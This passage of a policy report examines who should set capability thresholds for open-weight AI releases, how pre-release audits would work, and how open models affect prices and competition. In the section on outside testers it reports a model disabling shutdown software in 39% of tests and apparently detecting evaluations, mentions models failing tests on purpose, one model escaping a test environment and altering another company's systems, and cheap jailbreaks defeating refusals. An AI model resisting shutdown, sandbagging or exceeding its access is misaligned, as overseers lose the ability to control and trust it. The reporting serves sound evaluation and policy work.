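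The agency's test for acting doesn't mention open weights, but it would probably be stricter with them in practice. The agency could act when a risk assessment or an independent evaluation found that a developer's models "as deployed" posed a significant risk of catastrophe, even with their active safeguards. Since people can remove most safeguards from published weights, the same model could pass as a hosted service and fail as a download. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) considers capability testing easier to justify in law than a rule that singles out openness. Testing models as deployed would take openness into account without prohibiting it.

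The power to block a release is also weaker than Amodei's comparison with aircraft suggests. The agency would mainly review published documents, and a developer would have to publish a model's system card, which reports its abilities and risks, only when it deployed the model. The possible remedies for a violation are fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrects the problem and, in extreme cases, an order to restrict models already in use. These could work for a closed service, which the developer can switch off, but they would come too late for open weights. The proposal therefore needs a decision before publication, which these remedies don't provide.

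Anthropic suggests several limits on the agency that lawmakers could choose from. The agency might have to persuade a court before imposing a remedy, and developers could get a fast appeal. Another option would forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of risk. It would then enforce the rule, but outside evaluators would effectively set the threshold, because they would decide which risks were "significant" and the framework gives no figure for that.

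OpenAI published its own proposal eight days before Anthropic did. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a deployment. The institute adds that most of what the scheme needs to work has yet to be built, and that policymakers would have to build much of it.

The US government may already be blocking releases without a published threshold. In August, the advocacy group ARI (2026) claimed that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". This claim needs independent support because ARI was promoting its own plan for regulation at the time. In June, the government temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Financial Times reporting relayed by Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. Restricting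 foreign access is different from preventing a release, but it shows why a developer might prefer a written rule and a right of appeal over the discretion of officials.

### Safety institutes and standards bodies

*Beyond the Binary*, published by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes that technical experts set the threshold. Under its tiered scheme, developers could still publish most models openly. If a model exceeded the threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it, much as UK Biobank gives approved researchers access to medical data. Other researchers could experiment with it in a controlled sandbox without receiving the weights.

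Ideally, a global body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) would write the rules, but the think tank considers that process too slow for AI. In the meantime, it wants government AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds and testing methods and coordinate them internationally. The institutes would work with specialists in areas such as chemical weapons and critical infrastructure.

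These institutes could know things that no single developer does. They can compare models from several companies. In one version of the scheme, they can also use classified information from security agencies to design tests, then publish guidance that doesn't reveal it. Their staff don't profit from a release, but an institute may depend on companies' goodwill for access to unreleased models and on its government for money.

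Experts can disagree about where to put the threshold. *Beyond the Binary* compares two American reports on AI and biological weapons, one by the National Academies of Sciences and one by the research organisation RAND. Both found that making a biological weapon with AI still required substantial expertise. But the National Academies concentrated on specialised biological design tools and saw less urgency, while RAND looked mainly at language models and warned that they were rapidly approaching expert performance. One group could write a much stricter standard than the other.

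The institutes also have different priorities. The think tank describes Britain's as strongly committed to frontier safety and Singapore's as more interested in particular applications. Congress has not formally authorised the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A House draft described in FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* would establish the institute in law and authorise $100 million a year for three years, but its guidelines would remain voluntary, so developers could ignore a threshold they disliked. The tiers would restrict developers only if a legislature or an agency adopted the institutes' thresholds, and it could change them in the process.

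### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks accuses Amodei of regulatory capture, which means bending regulation to benefit the companies it is supposed to control. The charge, as Kahn summarises it, is that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only it can easily follow, eliminating competition from start-ups and open models. Sacks calls the proposed agency "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans get their driving licences, and predicts long queues of models waiting for approval while China imposes no such constraints.

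Sacks has a point about cost. A hypothetical compliance cost of $20 million a year would be 0.03% of the $65 billion annual revenue rate that Kahn gives for Anthropic, but 20% for a company with $100 million in revenue. Amodei replied in August that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, often by exempting developers below a certain revenue or training budget.

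Anthropic's proposals support him on small companies. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* of July 2025 exempted start-ups, with a revenue cutoff of around $100 million according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. The June 2026 proposal raised the cutoff to $500 million. A company trying to burden its small rivals would have lowered it. But the later proposal also requires much more than transparency, which may be why Anthropic wanted a higher cutoff.

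The exemption does less for larger open developers. One that spends more than $1 billion a year on research would be covered by the rule even if it earned very little, and publishing weights tends to reduce a developer's income because other companies can sell access to the same model. A dominant closed company would have more reason to fear a well-funded open rival than a tiny start-up. That is a good reason not to let Anthropic choose the numbers, although it doesn't show that Anthropic designed the rule to hurt such rivals, since a company with that much money can also build dangerous models. Mishcon de Reya similarly calls a capability threshold with exemptions for smaller developers "the right structure" but warns that AI labs should not set it alone.

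Kahn defends regulation by pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. But opening a restaurant doesn't take billions of dollars. Medicine is a closer comparison, because testing a drug is expensive and a rejected drug can't be sold. Amodei's own essay supports Sacks on this point. Amodei complains that drugs typically take seven or eight years to get through regulators, partly because the regulators assume that many will fail, and predicts that AI will overload the system with new candidates. He thinks AI models deserve more caution than the products people develop with them, but an agency that tests models could also build up a backlog. Even a three-month wait would matter to an open developer, because Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models lag closed ones by three months on average.

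The companies that oppose restrictions also have interests. Nvidia's chief executive led the July letter in support of open weights, and Nvidia sells the chips used to run them. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) notes that Google and OpenAI signed it although they depend on closed models, which left Anthropic as the only frontier lab to decline. That makes it hard to describe the dispute simply as closed companies against open ones. The signatories ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions", according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*, but someone has to judge when a restriction is no longer premature. An agency would also be captured if the signatories' lobbyists persuaded it to treat every restriction as premature.

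The risk of capture is a reason to spread the decision among people with different interests and make them publish their reasoning. SB 1047 would have done some of this through a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with one seat for the open-source community and others for the AI industry and for experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety.

### Changing the threshold later

Whoever sets the threshold will need to change it. A compute limit becomes too lax when developers learn to train dangerous models more cheaply, and too strict when defences improve or harmless models routinely exceed it. The proposals differ a lot in how this would happen:

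| Who sets it | How the threshold changes | Who can stop the change |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Management rewrites the company's framework | Nobody outside Meta, under the framework |
| European Union | The Commission amends the 10²⁵ figure, or designates a single model | Parliament or the member states can object to a new figure; courts can review a designation |
| California, under SB 1047 | A state agency would have updated the compute figure every year from 2027 | The Board of Frontier Models |
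| US Congress | It passes another law | Either chamber, or the president's veto unless Congress overrides it |
| Amodei's agency | It reviews which developers are covered at least once a year | Courts, if lawmakers adopt the proposed safeguards |
| Safety institutes | They publish new thresholds and tests | Governments and developers can decline to follow them |

Suppose a new training method produces a dangerous level of hacking ability with 4 × 10²⁴ operations, well under the EU's limit. Meta could tighten its own rules the same day. The Commission could designate the model without changing the general limit, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to such cases. To change the limit, the Commission would have to give Parliament and the member states three months to object, which they could extend by another three. An agency that reviews its threshold yearly might not act for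 a year. If open models lag closed ones by three months, they could catch up with the closed frontier of the day several times in that year.

Congress would probably be the slowest to set a threshold. The two sponsors of the broad AI package released their draft in June 2026 and split it into eleven bills to get it through the committees, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Representative Jay Obernolte, one of the sponsors, told the conference that Saxena covered, "It is a frustratingly slow process." If Congress wrote a number into law, the number could easily be out of date before the law took effect.

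Meta's ability to change its threshold quickly isn't always an advantage, because it can relax the threshold as quickly as it can tighten it, and it has most reason to relax it when a rival publishes a stronger model. Officials have the opposite incentive. People will blame them if attackers use a model they allowed, but hardly anyone will notice a competitor that never appeared because the threshold was too low. An agency may therefore tighten a limit more readily than it relaxes one, even when its staff are honest and no company has captured them.

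The EU's division of labour is probably the best of these arrangements. Legislators chose the procedure and a starting figure, and an agency updates the figure and handles exceptions, subject to objections and appeals. An American version could add an expiry date, so that a limit on open release would lapse unless the agency renewed it with current evidence. That would make it harder for officials to leave an old limit in place, and developers would have to make their case in public instead of quietly rewriting their own policies.

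## Who checks whether a model has crossed it

UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government institutes that test AI models, examined Kimi K3's hacking ability before its weights came out. They tested it after the hosted launch on July 16, and their joint assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), appeared on July 23, four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights. K3 completed the 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Under the trigger that Anterola and colleagues propose, one complete run puts a model over the threshold.

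Moonshot published the weights anyway (The Decoder, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, 2026). No government had adopted that trigger, and neither institute could block a release. The verdict would also have been uncertain, because one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate from about 0.3% to 45%. Under a rule that required good evidence of a rate above 5%, K3 would not have counted as crossing the threshold.

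### How an audit of an open release would run

The auditor first needs the weights in the form the developer plans to publish. An early version is a poor substitute because further training can add abilities. American officials have reportedly asked companies for versions as close to launch-ready as possible (Fortune, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026).

The auditor then has to get the model working properly, because with the wrong settings it could clear a dangerous model by accident. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI ran the model on its own servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check its setup. For mathematics, it used a prompt that Z.ai supplied, and scores were 5–10% lower without it.

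The evaluator also needs permission to test a model without its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. CAISI tested the closed models with their outer filters off but left every model's trained refusals in place.

Testing a model without safeguards also requires a secure environment. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a hacking test because Irregular, the outside company running the test, had misconfigured it. The model then altered another company's systems, as Tech Policy Press recounts.

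These checks take time, though perhaps less than developers fear. UK AISI and CAISI reported on K3 within a week of its hosted launch. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A few weeks would be enough for automated hacking tests but not for a trial with people, such as the eight-week laboratory study of novices.

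The auditor would compare the results with a trigger that everyone knew beforehand. The developer and the regulator should see the full results. The public should see the verdict and enough of the method to judge it, but not details that would help an attacker. If the developer could keep a bad result secret, it could hire another auditor.

If a model failed the test, its weights would stay unpublished. The developer could remove the dangerous ability and apply again, and the auditor should then try to train the ability back in. The developer could also wait until defences improved, or offer the model as a hosted service if that service passed a separate review. The developer would need a way to appeal, since a faulty test could delay it by months.

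Whether an audit comes before or after release matters because a failed audit has no remedy once the weights are out. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8, 22 days after the release. If it had found something alarming, it could have warned potential victims, but it couldn't have recalled the weights. Li Xiaojian of the safety company Fangcun AI told Global Times that open-weight models give outsiders more opportunity for scrutiny than closed ones. He is right, but most outsiders get that opportunity only after release, when it's too late for their findings to affect the decision to release the model.

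### What outside testers have found

The institutes' assessment of K3 measured danger fairly directly. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's code engine into working attacks, K3 scored 32.2%, against 76.2% for the leading American models. Those models took full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, and K3 in none. On the simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the American models step 28.5. K3 was still better at hacking than any other open-weight model the institutes had tested, and its safeguards didn't hinder it.

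CAISI's earlier report rated GLM-5.2 about as capable at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which put it roughly four months behind the frontier by that measure. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* similarly finds that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro match closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. For most of 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months.

CAISI also tested whether GLM-5.2 would refuse. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests but never refused in ten exploit-building tasks that didn't state a criminal purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI recorded how often and how fully it answered these questions but didn't check whether the answers were correct, so these results can't show how dangerous the model is in biology.

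SaferAI, a non-profit, also tested GLM-5.2 and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. That seems to contradict CAISI, but the most likely explanation is that the requests were framed differently. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it. DeepSeek is likely to have the same problem when it ranks its models against closed ones. CAISI could make the comparison because it had versions of the closed models with the outer filters off.

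*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), from the safety organisation FAR.AI, examined only the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The model refused every harmful request made directly, but methods that needed little skill got past its refusals 98–100% of the time. These results are strong evidence about the hosted service but much weaker evidence about the published weights.

Fangcun AI instead tested how DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaves as an agent. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model did better than earlier versions on several counts in 34 evaluations. But when warned of an imminent shutdown, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown cut that to 2%.

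| Assessment | Timing | Access | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI / CAISI on Kimi K3 | After the hosted launch, before the weights | Moonshot still controlled all access | Hacking ability, and whether safeguards blocked it |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2 | After release | Downloaded weights | Hacking and general ability; refusals in hacking and biology |
| SaferAI on GLM-5.2 | After release | Publicly available model | Hacking and biology ability; refusals |
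| FAR.AI on DeepSeek-V4-Pro | After release | DeepSeek's public service | Refusals |
| Fangcun AI on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October 4–25, with release on October 17 | DeepSeek's public service, no private access | Behaviour as an agent |

Only the K3 assessment clearly came before the weights were available, and it covered only hacking. The clearest case of a developer cooperating is Concordia AI's review of V4 Pro, which DeepSeek requested. None of the assessors in the table removed a model's trained refusals and then measured how much the model could help with a biological weapon, which is the test a release rule would need most.

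### What a passing result can miss

Published weights don't change, but the software people run them with gets better. An auditor can only use the tools available at the time of the test, while an attacker can connect the same model to next year's tools or train it on material the auditor never had. UK AISI thinks its own setup slightly underestimates open models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. A regulator could allow for this by setting the threshold somewhat below the capability level it actually fears. It could also have auditors retest published models every year, so that defenders would at least know what they were facing.

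A model may also detect that it is being tested. Fangcun warns that V4.1 Flash often seemed to detect that it was being evaluated, so its results may not reflect normal use. Training a copy to succeed at dangerous tasks before testing it makes it harder, though probably not impossible, for the model to fail them on purpose. This is another reason to demand the weights instead of access through a public service.

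A model's risk also depends on who uses it. Researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reported. An auditor can't list everyone who will download a model or know what other resources they have. A test in which the model works alone could badly underestimate what a skilled team could do with it if they need its help with only one difficult step.

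Tests can also overstate what a model can do. The simulated network has no defenders, so finishing the attack there doesn't mean a model could do it to a well-run company. Scores can also shift between rounds of testing. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 gave it 21.4% on ExploitBench, but The Decoder reports a score of 24.4% for the same model in the K3 assessment two weeks later. If the threshold were 23%, the model would have qualified for open release under the first score but not the second.

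### The federal testing framework

The main American programme for testing models before release began with an executive order of June 2, 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to:

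- ask the government whether a model qualifies;
- give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners;
- help choose those partners.

By its own terms, the order does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance for publishing a model, so it does not stop a developer from releasing one that does alarmingly well on the benchmark. The benchmark also measures only hacking, so a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

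The order doesn't mention open weights. Their exemption comes from the framework that officials finished in August, which the White House had not published by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Public information about it comes mostly from unnamed sources. Fortune reports that it covers closed models that are state of the art and present a national security risk, without clearly defining either condition. At a meeting on August 4, officials told American companies that Chinese open-weight models would not have to be tested, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. American ones are reportedly exempt too, according to Hess (2026) in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*. The exemption may not last, because officials said at the same meeting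 that they were considering extending the framework to open models, as Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP*.

Even developers in the programme may not learn much. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the government will share results with them only "as appropriate" and has no deadline for responding. Developers can do little to contest a designation because the records are classified and there is no defined standard. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that customers won't know which tests the government ran or what counted as a pass.

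Keeping the test questions secret is sensible, because a developer can train a model to do well on a public test, or badly on one that might block its release. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on a private software test, although Z.ai had placed it above Opus 4.7 in coding. But the rules can still be published, and a company planning an open release needs to know the threshold to comply with it. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works".

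### The case for reviewing open models too

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argued in Tech Policy Press against the exemption for open-weight models. His best example is Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 altered another company's systems. The framework covers that kind of model. Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in letting the successor skip the same tests just because people will be able to download it.

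Because anyone can strip out an open model's safeguards after release, evaluators should not rely on tests of refusals, and it is more important to find out what the model can do without safeguards. This is the better answer to the usual objection that removable safeguards make testing an open model pointless. MacCarthy answers instead that people can also remove the safeguards of closed models, by fine-tuning them or by training another model on their outputs. That answer is weak, because the developer of a closed model can watch for both and shut the account.

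He also argues that a review must be backed by a ban, and that a ban would work better than people assume because American law can reach the main download platforms and cloud companies. A determined attacker could still find a copy, but ordinary businesses would stay away. The ban would therefore limit careless use of a dangerous model, though people fear deliberate misuse more.

The exemption is defensible on practical grounds for Chinese models, because Moonshot is unlikely to volunteer an unreleased model for a classified review run partly by the NSA, and CAISI can download the weights once they are public. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, argued more broadly against compulsory rules, predicting that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it was adopted. But neither point justifies exempting an American company from a voluntary test because it publishes its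 weights. The framework now gives the government an early look at models that their developers can still fix or withdraw, but not at open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release.

### Annual audits and voluntary ones

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of covered models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. The auditor would have checked whether the company was following the law, which is different from checking whether a particular model was safe to publish. Annual audits are also poorly suited to open release, because an audit could find that a model shouldn't have been published months after it was.

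The state's later law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and has no exemption for open weights. It requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a summary of their risk assessments when they deploy a new model. The summary must state how far outside evaluators were involved, but the law does not require developers to use any.

In September 2026 six American AI companies made a broader promise, agreeing to internal controls, audits and third-party evaluations under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). President Trump aptly called this "self-policing". Meta and Nvidia, which both publish weights, signed the accord, so it could lead to audits of some open models. A federal task force announced in October has 120 days to report on subjects that include standards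 for advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing would go further than any of these.

### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays

An auditor that depends on developers for its income has a reason to pass them, but one that takes nothing from them may not get enough access. Fangcun received no money, free computing or private access from DeepSeek, which makes its criticism more credible, but it had to test through the same public service as everyone else. Concordia AI co-wrote Z.AI's risk framework, so it would be an awkward choice to judge Z.AI's models against that framework.

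Government institutes avoid the commercial conflict of interest but have another. CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which also restricts chip exports to Chinese developers, and its findings about Chinese models could easily influence that policy. The GLM-5.2 report doesn't seem biased against the model, since it credits it with better resistance to hijacking than other open-weight models. It also describes its methods in enough detail for others to repeat many of the tests. Still, a Chinese company would have reason to hesitate before giving CAISI unpublished weights. A joint test by institutes from several countries, like the one on K3, should be easier to trust. If commercial auditors do the testing, a regulator could collect the fees and assign the auditor so that developers couldn't choose a lenient one.

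The cost of an audit depends mostly on how thorough it is. Ten attempts at the simulated network, with up to 100 million tokens each, use at most a billion tokens, which would cost $3,000 to $15,000 at K3's prices of $3 to $15 per million. Extra training on the scale OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss, with a computing budget of at least a million dollars, could cost far more. Hiring specialists in biology and hacking adds to the cost, as does delaying the release. A large company could easily afford a full audit, but a university laboratory might have to spend more on one than it spent on the model.

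Smaller and open-source developers already worry that safety frameworks will entrench the biggest firms, Fortune reports, and only a handful of companies attended when officials presented the federal framework. A revenue cutoff would be the simplest way to exempt smaller developers, but one as high as SB 53's would also exempt Z.ai, which had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI. In June 2026, Z.ai released what was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world.

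A fairer system would run a cheap automated screen on every model above a modest compute threshold and fully audit only those that come close to the trigger. Most university models would never need a full audit. Some would, even though they cost little to make, such as a published model that a biology department has retrained on virus data. If a public institute did those audits for free, the only burden on the university would be the delay.

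## How much competition remains if the best models stay closed

If a model fails its audit, the developer may still sell access to it, but customers can download only the models below the threshold. Whether that leaves a competitive market depends on how open weights hold prices down and on how many customers need a model they can't download.

### How open weights hold prices down

A model is expensive to create but cheap to copy. GPT-4 cost around $100 million to train, according to NTIA's *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, but answering one more question costs only some computing time and electricity. The owner of a closed model charges more than this running cost, partly to recover the cost of training. A company that hosts someone else's open-weight model has no training cost to recover. Nagle and Yue (2025) explain in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* that any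 company can host the same open model, so competition among hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, counted 27 hosting companies in early 2025 and 90 by the end of the year. More than 20 of them sold access to some of the same models. Open models were about 90% cheaper than closed ones that did equally well on benchmarks. Closed models can have several sellers too. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's Claude, but Anthropic controls the terms and the price.

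Kimi K3 is an exception to the pattern of falling prices, since most hosts at first charged the same as Moonshot. Few hosts can spare enough chips to run it, and those that can have little reason to undercut each other while customers are waiting. Moonshot itself paused new subscriptions within days of the launch because it had run out of capacity, according to Taboga (2026), *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*.

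Open weights also make it easier to leave a supplier. A company that has built its product on a closed model may have to rebuild it if the developer raises the price. NTIA adds that a closed developer may cut off a start-up that threatens its business. With open weights, the start-up can keep its copy and move it to another host. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from the closed model Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

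The companies that signed July's letter in support of open weights also stress this freedom from lock-in (copy published by Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft has its own reason to like the argument. When it began offering Meta's open model in 2023, a spokesperson said that giving developers a choice of models would help make Microsoft the go-to cloud platform for AI. Open weights reduce the market power of companies that train models but may increase that of companies that own data centres.

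### What the Federal Trade Commission said

On July 10, 2024, technology staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two American competition authorities, published "On Open-Weights Foundation Models". They thought open weights, like open-source software, could lead to more innovation, competition and choice at lower cost. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, explained the reasoning to start-up founders two weeks later. In *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan*, Khan (2024) argued that big technology companies can shut out smaller ones by controlling the chips, data and engineers needed to train a model. A start-up that uses open weights can skip the training and spend its money on its product. It is also less exposed to a sudden price increase by a closed developer.

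Khan also pointed out that a licence can forbid users to compete with the developer, and that criminals were already using open models to clone voices for fraud. She warned of an "open-first, closed-later" strategy, in which a company publishes its work to attract users and closes it once they depend on it. A capability threshold could give such a company a respectable excuse for closing its models. When Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model, customers still had the earlier versions but could get the improvements only on Alibaba's terms. If an independent auditor had tested the model, customers would at least know whether it was dangerous.

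NTIA, writing the same month, expected most of the benefit to go to companies that build products on top of models. It thought open weights would have little effect on competition among the developers of the most advanced models, because so few companies could afford the computing power. If that was right, keeping only the most advanced models closed would sacrifice little competition. But open developers have since come much closer to the frontier than NTIA expected, so it would sacrifice more competition today.

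The FTC removed the statement from its website in September 2025, according to Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI*, after deleting hundreds of other posts from Khan's time as chair. The removal had no legal effect, since staff posts aren't binding. It also doesn't show that the government had turned against open weights, because the Trump administration had encouraged companies to publish them two months earlier in its AI Action Plan.

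### When an older model restrains the price of the best one

Suppose a customer can choose between the best closed model and an open one that is several months behind. If the model fails, an employee has to do the work instead. The most the customer should pay for the closed model is:

> price of the open model + (difference in success rates × cost of a failure)

The table applies this to two tasks, using the prices Taboga lists for Kimi K3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The success rates, the costs of failure and the amount of text are invented.

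| | Sorting a customer's complaint | Finding the cause of a rare crash in a large program |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens read and written | 20,000 and 4,000 | 2 million and 400,000 |
| Price with K3 | $0.12 | $12 |
| Price with Fable 5 | $0.40 | $40 |
| Success rate, K3 | 98% | 10% |
| Success rate, Fable 5 | 99% | 60% |
| Cost of a failure | $5 | $500 |
| Most the customer should pay for Fable 5 | $0.17 | $262 |

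To keep the customer with the complaints, Anthropic would have to cut its price by more than half. It could charge the customer with the crash more than six times its current price before K3 became the better buy. (The example assumes that both models use the same number of tokens. In practice K3 is wordy, so running a large set of tests on it cost 57% less than on Fable 5, although its tokens are 70% cheaper.)

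A rival closed model could hold down the price of the difficult task. At the prices Taboga gives, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol would cost $22. If Sol found the cause of the crash 58% of the time, the customer should pay no more than $32 for Fable 5, which is less than Anthropic charges. So if the best models stay closed, the price of the hardest work depends on several closed developers competing with each other.

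Customers normally benefit over time as open models catch up with closed ones. If an open model reached the same 58% at K3's price, the limit for Fable 5 would fall from $262 to $22. Nagle and Yue found that open models usually caught up on benchmarks within three to six months, so a closed developer could charge a high price for a new ability only temporarily. Under a fixed threshold, no open model could catch up on a task that needs a model above it, so competition from open models would never force that price down.

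Past prices fit this account. Demirer and colleagues estimate that models as good as the best of 2023 have become about 1,000 times cheaper. Yet the average price customers pay per token has hardly changed, because they keep moving to better models.

The effect on competition also depends on the kind of work. Demirer and colleagues found that people use models well below the frontier for translation and role-play, and that at least 90% of use went to models well below the best available. A threshold near the frontier would therefore leave most customers with an open alternative. The main exception is programming, where customers choose models close to the frontier. Programming is also the largest category of use on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sends customers' requests to hundreds of models, according to *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025).

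Programming is also where the proposed settlement's two aims, preserving competition and preventing misuse, conflict most. A model that is very good at finding faults in a company's software is likely to be good at finding faults that a hacker could use. A hacking threshold could therefore restrict the models that programmers most want to download. Tencent and Moonshot's approach of reducing hacking ability before release would ease this conflict if it left ordinary programming ability intact.

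### What people download, use and pay for

Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face between February 2025 and February 2026, and American models for 36.5%, according to the platform's own report, as relayed by the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*. These figures show who supplies open models, but not how well open models compete with closed ones, because closed models can't be downloaded. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, since one copy might serve a million customers and another might be deleted after an afternoon.

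OpenRouter sells access to both open and closed models. Nagle and Yue found that in 2025, closed models processed about 80% of the tokens on the platform and took more than 95% of the revenue. Their share of revenue was higher because they cost about six times as much as open models on average. For example, if 80 of every 100 tokens went to closed models at $6 each and 20 went to open models at $1 each, closed developers would collect $480 of the $500 spent, or 96%.

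Researchers who studied the same marketplace disagree about how open models fared that year. Aubakirova and colleagues, who work for OpenRouter and the venture capital firm a16z, report that open models' share grew steadily to about a third of all tokens by late 2025. Demirer and colleagues, who collected their data from OpenRouter's public pages, report that the share was consistently below 30% and had declined since August.

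The change in 2026 was much larger. Taboga tracked the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The last column of the table is a calculation that assumes their tokens still cost six times as much as everyone else's.

| Week beginning | All tokens on OpenRouter | Tokens processed by the four companies' closed models | Their share of tokens | Their estimated share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
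| January 20, 2025 | 0.53 trillion | 0.34 trillion | 64% | 91% |
| January 19, 2026 | 7.49 trillion | 4.61 trillion | 62% | 91% |
| July 20, 2026 | 58 trillion | 13.19 trillion | 23% | 64% |

On the estimate in the last column, the four companies still received nearly two thirds of the money in this market in July 2026, although they would seem to have lost control of it if we counted only tokens. Their closed models also processed almost 40 times as many tokens as in January 2025. Open models appear to have gained mostly from new use, and much less by taking existing work from closed ones.

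These shares may not represent the wider market. OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market for model access in 2025. Its customers can switch models easily, so they are probably more willing to do so than a company with a direct contract with OpenAI. That would make open models look stronger than they are elsewhere. But OpenRouter doesn't count models that people run on their own machines. The 77% of tokens that went elsewhere in July 2026 includes tokens for some closed models from other companies, and the week measured came just after K3's launch.

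Company revenues are even more lopsided. Kahn puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at $65 billion, more than 200 times the $300 million in recurring revenue that Taboga reports for Moonshot in June 2026. But a developer's revenue is a bad measure of what its open models are worth to customers. If a business replaces $600 of Claude with $100 of an open model, total revenue falls by $500 and the business is $500 better off. The $100 may go to a hosting company that pays the developer nothing. The newsletter Interconnects predicts that companies working with open models will earn far more in total than the closed developers, but that the revenue will be spread across many firms.

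The token share shows how much work customers are willing to give to open models. The revenue share is a better guide to closed developers' market power because it includes the extra amount they can charge. Sacks's complaint about a duopoly was about revenue, so a large supply of cheap open tokens doesn't refute it.

### Why customers keep paying more

Closed developers would have lost more of this revenue if customers had chosen models only on price and benchmark scores. Nagle and Yue found many customers paying for a closed model when an open one was cheaper and better on benchmarks. They estimated that switching in these cases would have saved $24.8 billion across the market in 2025, though they extrapolated from less than 1% of the market. They couldn't tell whether these customers wanted to avoid the cost of switching, distrusted foreign models or didn't know about the alternatives.

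Taboga thinks a large part of the answer is that customers buy a service, and the weights are only one part of it. A bank may also want search tools, guaranteed uptime, someone to call when the system breaks and a company it can sue, none of which come with downloaded weights. Some hosting companies sell support for open models, but the bank's lawyers may not be satisfied with a start-up that has been trading for only a year.

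Evidence on how customers respond to price also suggests that open models put limited pressure on closed ones. Comparing different models, Aubakirova and colleagues found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. This understates how much customers care about price, because the expensive models are often better. Demirer and colleagues avoided that problem by following daily price changes among companies that host the same model. A host that cut its price by 10% gained roughly 10% more use, or slightly more. That response is stronger, but still weak given that the hosts offer nearly the same product.

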